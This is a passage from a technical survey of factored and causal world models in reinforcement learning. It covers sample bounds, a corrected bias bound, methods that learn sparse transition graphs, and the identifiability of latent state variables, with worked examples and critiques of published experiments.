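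Learning the rewards takes some further queries, whose number doesn't depend on ε. Δ_P and Δ_R measure how far the scheme's transition probabilities and rewards are from the true ones. More data reduce ε, but not B. The factor C replaces the S × A of the flat rate. The logarithm of S × A grows in proportion to the number of variables, so the number of queries needed is not quite independent of the system's size.

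According to Lu and colleagues, this improves on the earlier bound of Chen and colleagues by a factor of up to the number of components. The comparison favours the simulator, since Chen and colleagues' learner has to reach each context through its own actions.

A second algorithm obtains nearly the same guarantee without storing a model. It is a form of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of every state-action pair. For each update, it assembles a next state by taking machine 4's part from a query in which machine 4 had the right context, machine 5's part from another such query for machine 5, and so on. Both algorithms still go through every state-action pair, so they save data but not computation.

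### The stated bias is too small

Lu and colleagues' preprint defines Δ_P as the largest error in the probability of any single next state. In a large system, each next state can be very improbable, so Δ_P can be tiny even for a very bad model.

In an example with n binary variables, variable 1 copies the current value of variable 2, and each of the other n − 1 variables is a fair coin toss at every step. Every next state that can occur has probability 2^−(n−1). A scheme that ignores variable 2 therefore has a Δ_P of at most 2^−(n−1), which halves with each variable added.

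Now let the reward be 1 whenever variable 1 is up. If variable 2 is up, variable 1 will certainly be up at the next step, while a learner that ignores variable 2 and averages over it predicts a probability of one half. Its value is wrong by γ/2, however many coins there are. If it instead samples with variable 2 fixed at "down", as the algorithm does, it concludes that variable 1 will never be up again. With γ = 0.9 and a highest possible value of 10, the errors are:

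| Number of variables | Stated bound on the bias | Error when averaging over variable 2 | Error with variable 2 fixed at "down" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.6 | 0.45 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 4.95 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.45 | 4.95 |

So the bound as stated is false. The policy can be just as badly affected. Suppose the action is a guess at variable 1's next value, an extra variable stores the guess, and each correct guess earns one unit of reward. A learner that uses variable 2 always guesses correctly, while one that ignores it is right half the time.

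The proof's only mistake on this point is in its last line. The proof bounds the value error with a matrix norm of the difference between the two transition functions, which is valid if that norm is the largest L1 error, meaning the largest sum of absolute errors over all next states. The last line instead uses the largest error in any single transition probability. Defining Δ_P as the largest L1 error over states and actions repairs the bound. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020), which concerns a local model with only a predicted influence from the rest of the system, already used the L1 error for this purpose.

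The paper appeared at ICML in 2025. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites that version but still states the theorem with the largest single error, and notes in a footnote that there is no sum over next states. The survey also tabulates B for a system of a hundred variables with ten values each. With Δ_P = 0.0001, B is 0.009 at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 at γ = 0.99. These are valid bounds if Δ_P is an L1 error. If Δ_P is the largest single error, a value of 0.0001 barely constrains the transition model, because the system has 10^100 possible next states.

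B is an upper limit on the bias, which may be much smaller. For instance, ignoring a parent of a variable that has no effect on rewards causes no value error. Enough data can therefore sometimes bring the error below B, although the survey calls B a floor.

The corrected bound is much less encouraging. Suppose each of ten machines has one ignored parent with a shift of 0.02, and the learner uses pooled estimates. The total error is then at most the sum of the local L1 errors, which is 0.2. At γ = 0.9, the simulation lemma bounds the value error at 90% of the highest possible value, and Lobel and Parr's tighter version bounds it at 47%. The ring would probably lose far less, but we can't prove that with this theorem.

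### Experiments

Lu and colleagues first tested the learners on a randomly generated problem that factors exactly, with three state variables and an action, each with five values. The components have 5, 5 and 25 contexts and share no parents, so 25 distinct queries can cover every context, compared with 625 to cover every state-action pair. Over 50 trials, the factored learners had smaller value errors than the flat ones at every sample size.

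The second problem had four variables with five values each and did not factor exactly. Over 200 trials, treating all four variables separately gave the smallest error with little data, but that error soon stopped falling. A model with two components did best with a moderate amount of data, and the flat model did best with a lot. *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same pattern for learned representations, where a factored class of models learns faster but may level off at an error that a joint class can eventually beat.

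The more realistic test used a wind farm that pays a penalty whenever it delivers more or less power than it promised. A 500 kWh battery can cover all, half or none of the mismatch. The state consists of the penalty price (8 levels), the mismatch (8 levels) and the battery's charge (50 levels), which with the three actions makes 9,600 state-action pairs. The scheme ignores any link between price and wind. Its largest component, the battery's charge with the action, has 150 contexts, and because the three components have no common parents, 150 distinct queries are enough.

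With 60,000 samples based on Californian data from 2020, the factored learner's penalties were 19.3% lower than the flat learner's. The evaluation covered 3,000 time slots, or about ten days at the data's five-minute resolution.

The flat learner was a weak baseline. It had about six samples per state-action pair, and it had to learn from data how the battery charges, although a known formula determines this exactly. In the paper's model, the battery's use also doesn't affect price or mismatch. A learner that used these two facts would only need to estimate transitions among the 64 combinations of price and mismatch, with over 900 records for each, and wouldn't have to assume that price and wind are independent. The 19.3% therefore doesn't measure how much that assumption contributed.

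Rawat simulated a different version of the problem, with hourly decisions and up to three extra variables that don't affect the reward. The factored learner kept a separate value table for each of the three relevant variables and added their entries. In the two cases that a coarse-grid planner could finish within ten minutes, the learner's average return was about 2% to 3% below the planner's. A standard neural network came within 1% of the planner, although it had no information about which variables were relevant. Using separate tables probably reduced the factored learner's return, because the value of stored energy depends on price and wind together. The experiment compared returns and computing time, not data requirements, and did not use Lu and colleagues' algorithms.

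### Choosing the scheme from data

In both wind-farm studies, the researchers supplied the structure. Lu and colleagues treat the factorisation scheme as a setting to tune, with a finer scheme when data are scarce and a coarser one when the target is more precise. Their bound can't be used to choose the scheme, because calculating Δ_P requires the true transition probabilities.

Hallak and colleagues' G-SCOPE makes part of this choice from data, since it adds weaker parents only as the log grows, but it doesn't select which variables to join into one component. *Improving Generalization with Approximate Factored Value Functions* instead presents a method for learning a new state representation in which an unstructured problem approximately factors.

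A simple alternative is to fit several schemes to part of the log and compare the log-likelihoods they assign to the rest. Unlike the largest single error, the difference in log-likelihood does not shrink as variables are added. In the coin example, ignoring variable 2 lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, or about 0.69, per transition for any n. Including the weak parent improves the held-out log-likelihood on average after about 900 visits. This threshold is the same as for squared error, because for small errors the expected loss in log-likelihood is proportional to the squared error.

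However, the held-out records come from the old policy. If the weak parent is up in only 10% of them, the threshold rises from 900 visits to 2,500, because the pooled estimate is close to the truth in the other 90%. If a new policy keeps the parent up most of the time, the scheme that did better on the held-out records could be the wrong one for that policy. Steier lists as an open problem how approximation error, sample size and coverage jointly limit the quality of a policy learned from a fixed data set.

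## Neural networks that learn a sparse transition graph

Almost all the methods described so far find parents by counting how often each context occurs. This stops working when variables are continuous. For example, a robot's gripper is almost never in exactly the same position twice, so almost no context would occur more than once. A neural network can share data between similar contexts, because it tends to predict similar outcomes for similar inputs. Finding a variable's parents then means finding which inputs the network needs to predict it.

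### Masking one input at a time

The method that Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, introduced hides one input at a time. To test whether variable i is a parent of variable j, a network predicts j's next value twice, once from the whole current state and action and once from everything except s_i. The learner keeps the edge if hiding s_i makes the prediction worse by at least a threshold ε. It measures this by the conditional mutual information

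$$\mathrm{CMI}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(s'_j \mid s, a)}{P(s'_j \mid s_{-i}, a)}\right]$$

where s_{−i} means all the current variables except i. This is the test that holds all the other current variables fixed, with networks in place of counts.

In the earlier log of 1,200 evenly spread records, knowing machine 3's status as well as machine 4's reduces the misfit for machine 4 from 519 to 456. Dividing this reduction of 63 by the number of records gives a conditional mutual information of about 0.052.

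Training a separate network for every pair of variables would take d² networks. Wang and colleagues need only d. Their network for variable j turns each input into a list of 64 or 128 numbers, takes the largest number in each position across all the inputs, and predicts from the result. To hide an input, they set its numbers to −∞, so that it never supplies the largest one. The same network can therefore predict from any subset of the inputs. For each variable j, training maximises

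$$\ln \hat P(s'_j \mid s, a) + \ln \hat P(s'_j \mid s_{-i}, a) + \ln \hat P(s'_j \mid \mathrm{pa}(j))$$

with a randomly chosen i each time. The first two terms train the predictions that the test compares. The third trains the final model, which sees only the parents found so far. The learner calculates the conditional mutual information on the 10% of records that it keeps out of training.

An exploring agent can also choose what data to collect. It earns a reward whenever the prediction from all inputs is more accurate than the one from the current parents, since this suggests that a parent is missing.

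The main alternative is to learn the mask directly. The learner assigns each possible edge a probability and trains these probabilities along with the network, with a penalty for every edge it uses. With perfect training, it would keep an edge only if the edge improved the average log-likelihood by more than the penalty, so the penalty would serve the same purpose as ε.

### What a fixed threshold misses

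Conditional mutual information is an average over the data, so it depends on how often a parent matters as well as how much. In records where machine 4 is up and nobody reboots anything, machine 3's conditional mutual information with machine 4's next state is 0.10 if machine 3 is down in half of them. It is only 0.005 if machine 3 is down in 1% of them, although its failure is just as harmful. With ε = 0.02, one of the values Wang and colleagues used, the learner would drop the edge if machine 3 were down in fewer than about 4% of these records.

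More data of the same kind will not restore it. BIC differs because its penalty per record shrinks as the log grows. For adding machine 3 to {4}, that penalty falls from 0.006 at 1,200 records to 0.0001 at 120,000.

The theorem behind the method counts any dependence above zero as an edge, so it has no such threshold. It assumes faithfulness, a fully recorded Markov state, no effects within a step and independent next values. It also assumes every variable depends on its own previous value. Wang and colleagues note that the state must not contain redundant information, such as both a robot's joint angles and the position of its hand. Each would make the other look unnecessary, as with two machines that always have the same status.

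### How well causal dynamics learning worked

Wang and colleagues compared the method with learned masks on two kinds of simulated task. In the "chemical" task, there are ten objects with colours and positions. An action repaints one object, and this can change the colours of others according to a hidden graph. In the manipulation task, a robot arm works at a table with three cubes and three markers that move at random. This task has 23 state variables and 552 possible edges. The last column gives the accuracy of a graph with no edges at all, calculated from the simulator's description and the published error rates:

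| Task | Masking test | Learned masks | No edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, many causes of one effect | 100.0% | 99.4% | 95% |
| Chemical, chain | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96% |
| Chemical, every earlier object affects every later one | 99.1% | 97.7% | 91% |
| Manipulation | 90.2% | 84.4% | 76% |

Because most possible edges are absent, accuracy makes the graphs look better than they are. On the manipulation task, 98% of the edges that the masking test found were real, but it found only 61% of the real ones, missing about 50 of roughly 135. Many of the missed edges involved the two cubes that the robot can't move, which affect the arm only by blocking it. Contact was infrequent, so their average effect was small.

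The chain is easier than it looks because no edge runs from one object's current colour to another's next colour. Repainting an object changes the next object in the chain within the same step, so an object's new colour depends on its predecessor's new colour, not the predecessor's current colour. In both the chain and the densest graph, the simulator breaks the assumption that next values are independent. The method still recovered nearly all the edges in both graphs, which is mildly encouraging.

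A more serious problem is that, for both methods, Wang and colleagues picked the final threshold that agreed best with the true graph, which a user wouldn't have. The probability that a randomly chosen real edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one doesn't depend on a threshold. On the manipulation task, this probability was 0.81 for the masking test and 0.89 for learned masks, so the masking test's lead there depends partly on having a good threshold.

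The experimenters also measured prediction accuracy in unseen states, which they created by changing variables that don't affect the predicted quantity, such as the markers on the table. On familiar states, sparse and dense models predicted about equally well. On unseen ones, the dense models' accuracy fell by 60% to 90% in some of the harder environments, while the masking method's accuracy hardly changed. One of the dense models had the same architecture as the masking method but with nothing masked, so the mask explains the difference between those two.

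This test suits a sparse model very well, since the markers can't affect a network's predictions if they aren't among its inputs. The changes were also extreme. In the chemical task, object positions normally stayed within a few hundredths of zero, and the test drew them from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000. One dense model, a graph neural network, did about as well as the masking method when the standard deviation was 100 on the simplest graph and 10 on the other two. On the manipulation task, its performance dropped sharply even with a modest shift, which put most of the markers off the table.

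The third measurement was reward. The method needed less data than its competitors on lifting and stacking a cube, but its advantage was less obvious on the simpler tasks. The graph helped by making the transition model sparse and by letting the learner drop every variable that the robot neither controls nor needs for predicting what it controls. The learner would then be unable to learn a reward that depends on a dropped variable, such as a reward for opening a door at 1 pm.

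*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by also learning which variables affect the reward. Its method, causal bisimulation modelling, shares one transition graph among tasks and then selects the variables each task needs.

### Graphs that change with the situation

A gripper affects a cube only when the two touch. Even if they touch in only 1% of states, a single graph for all states must include an edge from the gripper to the cube. Local graphs, which are specific to each state, can omit that edge in the other 99%.

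Pitis and colleagues used this in 2020 for counterfactual data augmentation, which makes new training records out of old ones. If the gripper is far from the cube in two records, the gripper and the cube move independently in each, so the learner can combine the gripper's movement from the first record with the cube's movement from the second. The new record is valid, although it was never observed, provided that the gripper and the cube are still apart in the combined state. A thousand records without contact give up to a million combinations, but none of them adds information about what happens on contact.

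To do this, the learner has to identify which parts interact in which states. It can use a network that outputs a separate mask for each state, or it can learn a limited number of regimes. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025), a network turns the current state into a list of numbers and matches it to the nearest of several learned reference lists. Each reference list has its own table of edge probabilities. In the gripper example, one list could come to represent "touching" and another "apart". The agent also seeks out situations that help it learn these graphs.

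*Causal Process Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning inside the world model to rebuild a sparse graph at every time step. *WhatIf* (2026), a method for robotic manipulation, also makes the graph depend on the action, so the graph can change when the planner evaluates a different action, such as one that makes the gripper reach the cube. It learns whether an edge exists separately from how strong the edge is.

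A learner that chooses a local graph for each state may choose the wrong one in unfamiliar states. Wang and colleagues compared their fixed graph with Neural Production Systems, which lets each variable depend on just one other, chosen according to the state. On the chemical task with many causes of one effect, the accuracy of Neural Production Systems fell from 88% in familiar states to 36% in unseen ones, while the fixed graph's accuracy was 97% in both. The limit of one parent accounts for some of the gap in familiar states, but Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to Neural Production Systems selecting irrelevant variables as parents when those variables have unfamiliar values.

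### Swapping what the reward ignores

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, build their augmentation around the reward instead of physical contact. Their method, CIP, works in three stages:

1. It estimates how strongly each state variable affects the reward, and swaps the ones below a threshold between records.
2. It estimates how strongly each component of the action affects the reward, and gives the important components more weight.
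3. It adds a bonus for actions that have a large influence on the next state.

CIP outperformed existing methods on 39 continuous-control tasks in five environments. These results measure reward for the whole method, so they don't isolate the graph's contribution.

One weakness of the first stage is that it uses DirectLiNGAM, which assumes linear effects. In the door experiment of Caron and colleagues, the reward was 0.1 − 0.1x² plus noise, where x is the state of the door. If x is spread evenly around zero, the best linear model gives it no weight, so a linear test would miss the only variable that affects the reward.

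The swapping rule also depends only on the immediate reward. Suppose only machine 5 in the ring earns a reward. Machine 4 then has no direct effect on the reward, so the rule lets the learner replace machine 4's values with those from another record. But machine 5 stays up with probability 0.9 when machine 4 is up and 0.5 when it is down. In evenly spread data, the swapped records would show 0.7 in both cases. If half the training data were swapped records, machine 4's apparent effect would shrink from 0.4 to 0.2. To be safe, a swap must move a whole group of variables that doesn't interact with the rest, as in the example of the gripper and the cube.

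### Delayed effects

All these graphs connect one step to the next. In some systems an action takes longer to have an effect, and the learner doesn't know how long. *D3HRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate graph for each possible delay up to a chosen maximum. For each graph, it trains networks on randomly sampled sets of parents and adjusts the probability of each edge. It keeps edges whose probability reaches 0.8.

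Many of these edges will be false. Suppose one action produces both wood and stone three steps later. The amount of wood changes slowly, so the amount four steps ago may help predict the amount of stone now. D3HRL therefore calculates the mutual information between the cause and effect of each candidate edge, conditional on the effect's other parents and the cause's own parents. It then trains a hierarchy of policies in which simpler effects serve as subgoals for harder ones.

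This requires the strong assumptions that there are no hidden causes, that all the causes of an effect act with the same delay, and that the effect occurs only when all of them are in place. A lamp that either of two switches can turn on would violate the last assumption. Zhao and colleagues report that D3HRL accurately found the delays and chains of causes in modified versions of two grid-based games, 2D-Minecraft and MiniGrid, and that this made learning the tasks more efficient.

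The maximum delay has to cover the true delay. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) tested a different method on a door that opens three steps after an agent presses a switch. The method found none of the true mechanism when it could look back only one or two steps, and about 60% of it when it could look back three or more.

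### Does the graph explain the improvement?

Methods that learn a graph usually differ from their competitors in other ways, but the door experiment was a fairly clean comparison. All three agents used the same algorithm to improve their policies, and the two with a model both trained on simulated steps. The causal agent first ran independence tests on data from a random policy, then trained a separate group of networks for each variable using only that variable's parents as inputs. Late in training it also relied entirely on simulated steps, which may have made some difference. But there were just two state variables, so the graph only had to show that the light doesn't affect the reward.

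For agents built on language models, the evidence is harder to interpret. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a paper due to appear at a conference in May 2027, studied agents that work with several connected components, such as a shop's payment and shipping systems. Their method, CausalCompose, records which actions in one component lead to changes in another. It then uses these links to check each action that the language model proposes. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on two customer-service domains of τ-bench:

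| What the agent received | Household | Retail | Airline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Model of past sequences, no graph | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| The true graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

CausalCompose did best throughout, even against an agent that received the true graph. That agent already had the correct structure, so CausalCompose's advantage over it must come from how it uses the structure, or from chance. In a separate test on τ-bench, presenting the same true graph with the current goal highlighted raised the success rate from 45% to 75%.

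Chance could explain these differences, because the samples are small. On the 134 household tasks, using the true graph produced one more success than using no world model. Most of the retail figures are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some conditions had only 21 attempts. If so, the true graph produced 11 successes there and the sequence model seven. Song and Cai advise treating results reported without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

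Their simulations show more clearly how much a correct graph can help. They added a hidden cause that affected both the actions and the outcomes. As they increased its strength from 0 to 1, the squared error of the model without a graph rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true graph stayed at 0.04.

Learning such a graph is another matter. Their theorem says that with N trials per link, the probability of missing any of the E true links is at most

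$$E\,e^{-Nqr}$$

where q is the lowest probability that a trial includes the required action and r is the lowest probability of detecting the response. With 20 links and qr = 0.1, 60 trials are enough to find them all with 95% confidence. But the rule in the theorem accepts a link after a single positive trial, and the theorem says nothing about false links. If a trial gave a false positive just 1% of the time, a link that didn't exist would have a 45% chance of acceptance after 60 trials.

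Ghosh and colleagues tested the graph's contribution most directly. They trained 1,240 models on recordings of simulated agents working together to open doors in sequence, navigate without colliding, or pass one another in a narrow corridor. Each agent normally followed an expert policy but took a random action with probability σ. The researchers estimated a graph from each data set and used it to weight the inputs of a neural network. They also trained a network without a graph on the same data.

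Across all the models, those with better graphs tended to predict better when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. But more random actions improved both the graphs and the predictions, and the relationship disappeared among models with the same σ, so it is not good evidence for learning a graph. When the agents' full state was visible, the network without a graph predicted just as well as the one with it. More random actions reduced the error by up to a factor of 100.

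As in the thermostat example, random actions supply the missing combinations, and an ordinary network can then learn which inputs matter.

The graph helped in some conditions. The model with the graph had 0.84 times the error of the one without it in unseen positions, and 0.49 times in familiar ones, when the agents saw only part of the state, had trained in only some positions and then moved to a stretched version of the room. But a wrong graph was worse than none, and it did more harm to models trained with more random actions.

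Random actions are expensive with several agents. Ghosh and colleagues' error bound for n agents and N trajectories is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\sigma^n}}$$

With four agents and σ = 0.1, the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many trajectories as it would if the agents always acted at random. The paper proves this only for problems with finitely many states and finds that too much randomness can hurt, so the formula is a rough guide.

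The choice of variables could matter even more. In the navigation task, each agent's state included raw readings from a distance sensor, many of which carried overlapping information. Removing these readings cut the error under unfamiliar behaviour by up to a factor of 157.

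## When the variables themselves are unknown

All the methods so far start from a list of variables. An administrator who sees only a camera image of the server room, or a code between 1 and 1,024, must first choose the variables, and that choice determines whether the product formula holds.

### One system, three descriptions

Suppose two bits, x and y, flip independently at each step, x with probability 0.1 and y with probability 0.2. The variables u = x and v = x XOR y (exclusive-or) describe the same system without losing information, since y = u XOR v.

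The bit v flips when exactly one of x and y flips, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 in every state. So each new bit still has only itself as a parent. But u and v flip together whenever x flips and y doesn't, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the flips were independent, this probability would be 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026. Unlike the old bits, the new ones depend on each other within a step, so the product formula fails for them.

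There are only three ways to describe four states by two bits, ignoring the order of the bits and the choice of which value to call 1:

| Description | Chance that each bit flips | Chance that both flip | Product of the two chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x and y | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| x and x XOR y | 0.1 and 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| y and x XOR y | 0.2 and 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.052 |

The last two columns agree only in the first row. A learner with unlimited data could therefore identify x and y, even if it sees the four states as unrelated labels.

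A bad choice of variables can also destroy sparsity. Suppose someone describes the ring with ten running parities, where bit i records whether an odd number of machines 1 through i are up. The tenth bit's next value then depends on all ten current bits, so its table has 11,264 contexts instead of 44.

There are about 10^2630 ways to describe 1,024 labels by ten bits, again ignoring order and naming. The learner also can't tell from a new label which machines are up, so it has to see every state at least once, and thirty machines have about a billion states. A camera image is more useful than a label, because the lamp on machine 4 looks the same whatever the other machines are doing.

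### When unlimited data can't choose

Now let both bits flip with probability 0.5, so that each is a fresh fair coin at every step. Then u and v are independent fair coins too, and all three descriptions satisfy the product formula. Some ambiguity remains even if only x is a fair coin and y still flips with probability 0.2. In that case y and v flip together with probability 0.1, which equals 0.2 × 0.5, so the learner can't tell whether the other variable besides y is x or x XOR y.

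Rewards may determine which variables the learner should use. A reward for x = 1 depends on one variable if the learner uses x and y, but on both if it uses y and v = x XOR y. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) proves a result of this kind, that training on many tasks with a bias towards simple functions makes the hidden variables identifiable. Which variables count as simple then depends on the tasks. If the tasks rewarded x = 1 and x XOR y = 1, the learner would have reason to choose x and v.

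Continuous variables have a similar problem. Suppose two hidden variables each follow z' = 0.9z plus Gaussian noise, with independent noise of the same size. For any rotation Q of the two axes,

$$Qz' = 0.9\,Qz + Q\varepsilon$$

and the rotated noise Qε has the same distribution as ε. The rotated variables obey the same equations as the originals, so no data can reveal the true axes. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, give the example of a ball moving in two dimensions, whose position any two perpendicular axes may describe equally well.

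A rotation can worsen the fit of a factored model. Two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate can reach its largest value only when the other is zero, so the rotated variables are dependent. In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026) suggest that a rotation always preserves the fit because it doesn't change volumes. Their argument works for Gaussian noise that spreads equally in all directions, because rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged.

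### What a learner can hope to recover

Some ambiguity is harmless. No data could show whether the designer of the system listed machine 3 before machine 4, or measured temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Theorems in this area therefore aim to recover the variables up to reordering and separate rescaling. Formally, there must be a reordering ρ and invertible functions h_i such that

$$s_{\rho(i)} = h_i(z_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

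where s are the true variables and z the learned ones. "Rescaling" is a loose term, since h_i can be any invertible function of one variable, such as a cube. These changes don't affect the product formula or the number of parents, so every method for given variables works equally well on z.

A weaker guarantee recovers several variables only up to an invertible function of all of them together. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proves that four consecutive observations can identify a hidden, changing influence, such as wind pushing on a simulated robot, up to such a function. The paper points out that this is enough for prediction and planning, which is right for a planner that treats the hidden influence as a single object. But turning x and y into u and v is also such a function, so the guarantee doesn't preserve the factored structure.

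Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) partly solve this problem in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*. They sort hidden variables into four blocks, according to whether the action directly affects a variable and whether the variable influences the reward, now or later. For a driver, the car's speed has both properties. Other cars influence the reward, but the driver doesn't directly control them. The driver does control the music, which doesn't influence the reward, and the distant scenery has neither property.

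Their theorem concerns the function that turns the hidden variables, plus any leftover influences on the reward, into the camera image and the total future reward. It makes two main assumptions:

- The function is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image and the future reward together determine everything hidden.
- Its partial derivatives vary enough from state to state. A linear function fails this condition, because its derivatives are constant.

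The learner can then recover each block up to an invertible function of the whole block. This lets it ignore the two blocks that don't influence the reward, but it doesn't separate the variables within a block. In the ring, the administrator can reboot every machine and every machine earns a reward, so all ten belong to the same block. A guarantee of this kind would therefore still allow the learned representation to mix the ten together through any invertible function.

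### Sparse graphs and changing noise

To separate individual variables, the learner needs some further fact about the system. One possibility is that the true graph is sparse. Go back to the two Gaussian variables, but let the second follow z' = 0.5z plus noise. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new variables follow

$$u' = 0.7u + 0.2v + \text{noise}, \qquad v' = 0.2u + 0.7v + \text{noise}$$

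The noise terms are still independent, so the product formula holds, but each variable now has two parents instead of one. A learner that looks for the fewest edges will choose the original axes.

*World Action Verifier* (2026) restates a general theorem of this kind by Lachapelle and colleagues. If the image is a smooth, invertible function of the hidden variables, and the graph from variables and actions to next variables is sparse in a suitable pattern, the learner can recover the variables up to reordering and separate rescaling. Sparsity alone is not enough. For example, if two variables each follow z' = 0.9z, every rotation of them gives a graph with the fewest possible edges, so the learner cannot use sparsity to identify the original pair.

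Changing noise can help in that case. Suppose the noise is twice as large at night in the first variable but unchanged in the second. At night the two noise variances are 4 and 1, and after a 45-degree rotation the noise terms have a correlation of 0.6. Only the original axes satisfy the product formula both by day and by night. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) proves that once a learner has identified the state variables, it can also identify the hidden factors behind such shifts.

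### Knowing which variables someone changed

CITRIS learns from interventions. At each time step, the learner knows which hidden factors were intervened on, but not the values they were set to. A factor may be a group of numbers, such as an object's position in three dimensions. Lippe and colleagues assume that the factors follow a dynamic Bayesian network in which they don't affect each other within a time step, and that each image determines the values of all the factors.

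The learner maps each image to learned variables, divides them into one group per factor plus a leftover group, and predicts each factor's group from only the previous step and that factor's intervention indicator. Among the models that fit the data best, it picks the one with the most information in the leftover group. The theorem states that group i then contains exactly the part of factor i that its intervention changes, provided the factor still responds to its own indicator when any one other indicator is held fixed.

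That part can be smaller than the whole factor. In one example, a ball moves around inside one of two boxes, and the only intervention moves it to the same position in the other box. The learner can identify which box the ball is in, but it puts the ball's position within the box in the leftover group because no intervention affects that position.

The condition on the indicators rules out any indicator that is a function of another. Lippe and colleagues prove that if two factors only ever receive interventions together, or never receive any, then in some systems no learner can separate them. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes the requirement as an intervention on exactly one factor of every pair. Such an intervention must happen at some steps but not at every step. If the administrator rebooted exactly one of machines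 3 and 4 at every step, each indicator would determine the other, and the condition would fail.

The ring's 11 actions easily satisfy the condition, but an administrator who could reboot groups of machines would need fewer. With n group actions, each machine has a pattern of n yes-or-no entries showing which actions reboot it. No pattern may be constant, and no two may be equal or opposite, so n actions allow at most 2^(n−1) − 1 machines. Four actions allow seven machines and five allow fifteen, so five would be enough for the ring.

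In experiments on computer-generated images of a teapot, the researchers intervened on each factor at 10% of steps. The better version of CITRIS recovered the factors with an average R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for the best earlier method. However, *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) found that CITRIS failed to recover the factors that experimenters controlled in a simple physical system. The cause is unclear, but messy real-world data can't fully explain the failure, because CITRIS also failed on synthetic images of the same system.

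*BISCUIT* (2023) removes the need to know the targets. The learner sees some information about the agent's actions, such as the position of a robot arm, and must work out which variables the agent is interacting with. Each variable must have two modes of behaviour, one with an interaction and one without. For instance, a door moves differently while the robot pushes it. The *BISCUIT UAI Poster* lists two main assumptions: every variable has a distinct pattern of interactions, and its behaviour varies enough, either between the two modes or over time. Gaussian noise is allowed if the mean changes over time, a condition that excludes the rotating example. The method accurately identified the variables in three simulated robotics data sets.

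### Comparing an action with doing nothing

The method of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), suits the ring particularly well. It compares what follows an action a with what follows a "do nothing" action a_0. Suppose a affects only variable j. In the product formula, the terms for all the other variables are the same under both actions, so they cancel. The correction for turning states into images cancels as well, which leaves

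$$\frac{P(x' \mid x, a)}{P(x' \mid x, a_0)} = \frac{P_j(s'_j \mid s, a)}{P_j(s'_j \mid s, a_0)}$$

where x and x' are the current and next images.

Suppose machine 3 is down and machine 4 is up. Machine 4 will be up at the next step with probability 1 after a reboot and 0.5 if the administrator does nothing. The ratio is therefore 2 for every next image that shows machine 4 up and 0 for every one that shows it down, whatever the other nine machines do. A classifier trained to predict which of the two actions was taken needs to extract only the status of machine 4 from the images.

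The theorem guarantees recovery of the variables up to reordering and separate rescaling. It assumes a smooth, invertible relation between states and images, an accurate learned transition model, and, for every variable, some action that noticeably affects it. It also assumes that each action changes the predicted behaviour of at most one *learned* variable. This last condition concerns the result of training, and nobody has proved that training will meet it. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the classifiers push the learner towards meeting it.

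They tested ACF on images from four small grid worlds. The table shows how well each learned variable predicted its matching true variable, as an average R² corrected for natural correlations between the true ones. The last column shows the worst leak, meaning how well a learned variable predicted a true one that it wasn't supposed to represent:

| Problem | ACF | Best other method | Worst leak in ACF |
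| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain grid | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.000 |
| Four rooms | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Taxi | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Door and key | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

ACF had the highest average on every problem, but the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped on all except the four-rooms problem, where the effect of moving forward depends on which way the agent faces. The low score on the last problem is partly expected because the agent can't control the door's position. An ablation gives only weak support for the central idea. Removing the classifiers that compare actions lowered the score on that problem from 0.57 to 0.51, which is within the margin of error, while removing a standard objective for predicting the next state lowered it to 0.20.

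On Taxi, the researchers also planned with models built on the learned variables. ACF led to better plans than any other learned representation, but worse plans than variables chosen by an expert.

### FactoRL

None of these theorems gives the number of samples needed. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes older work that does so for block MDPs, in which each observation reveals which of M hidden states produced it. Steier reports that HOMER, an algorithm from that work, needs a number of samples polynomial in M. That doesn't help with a factored system, where M grows exponentially with the number of factors.

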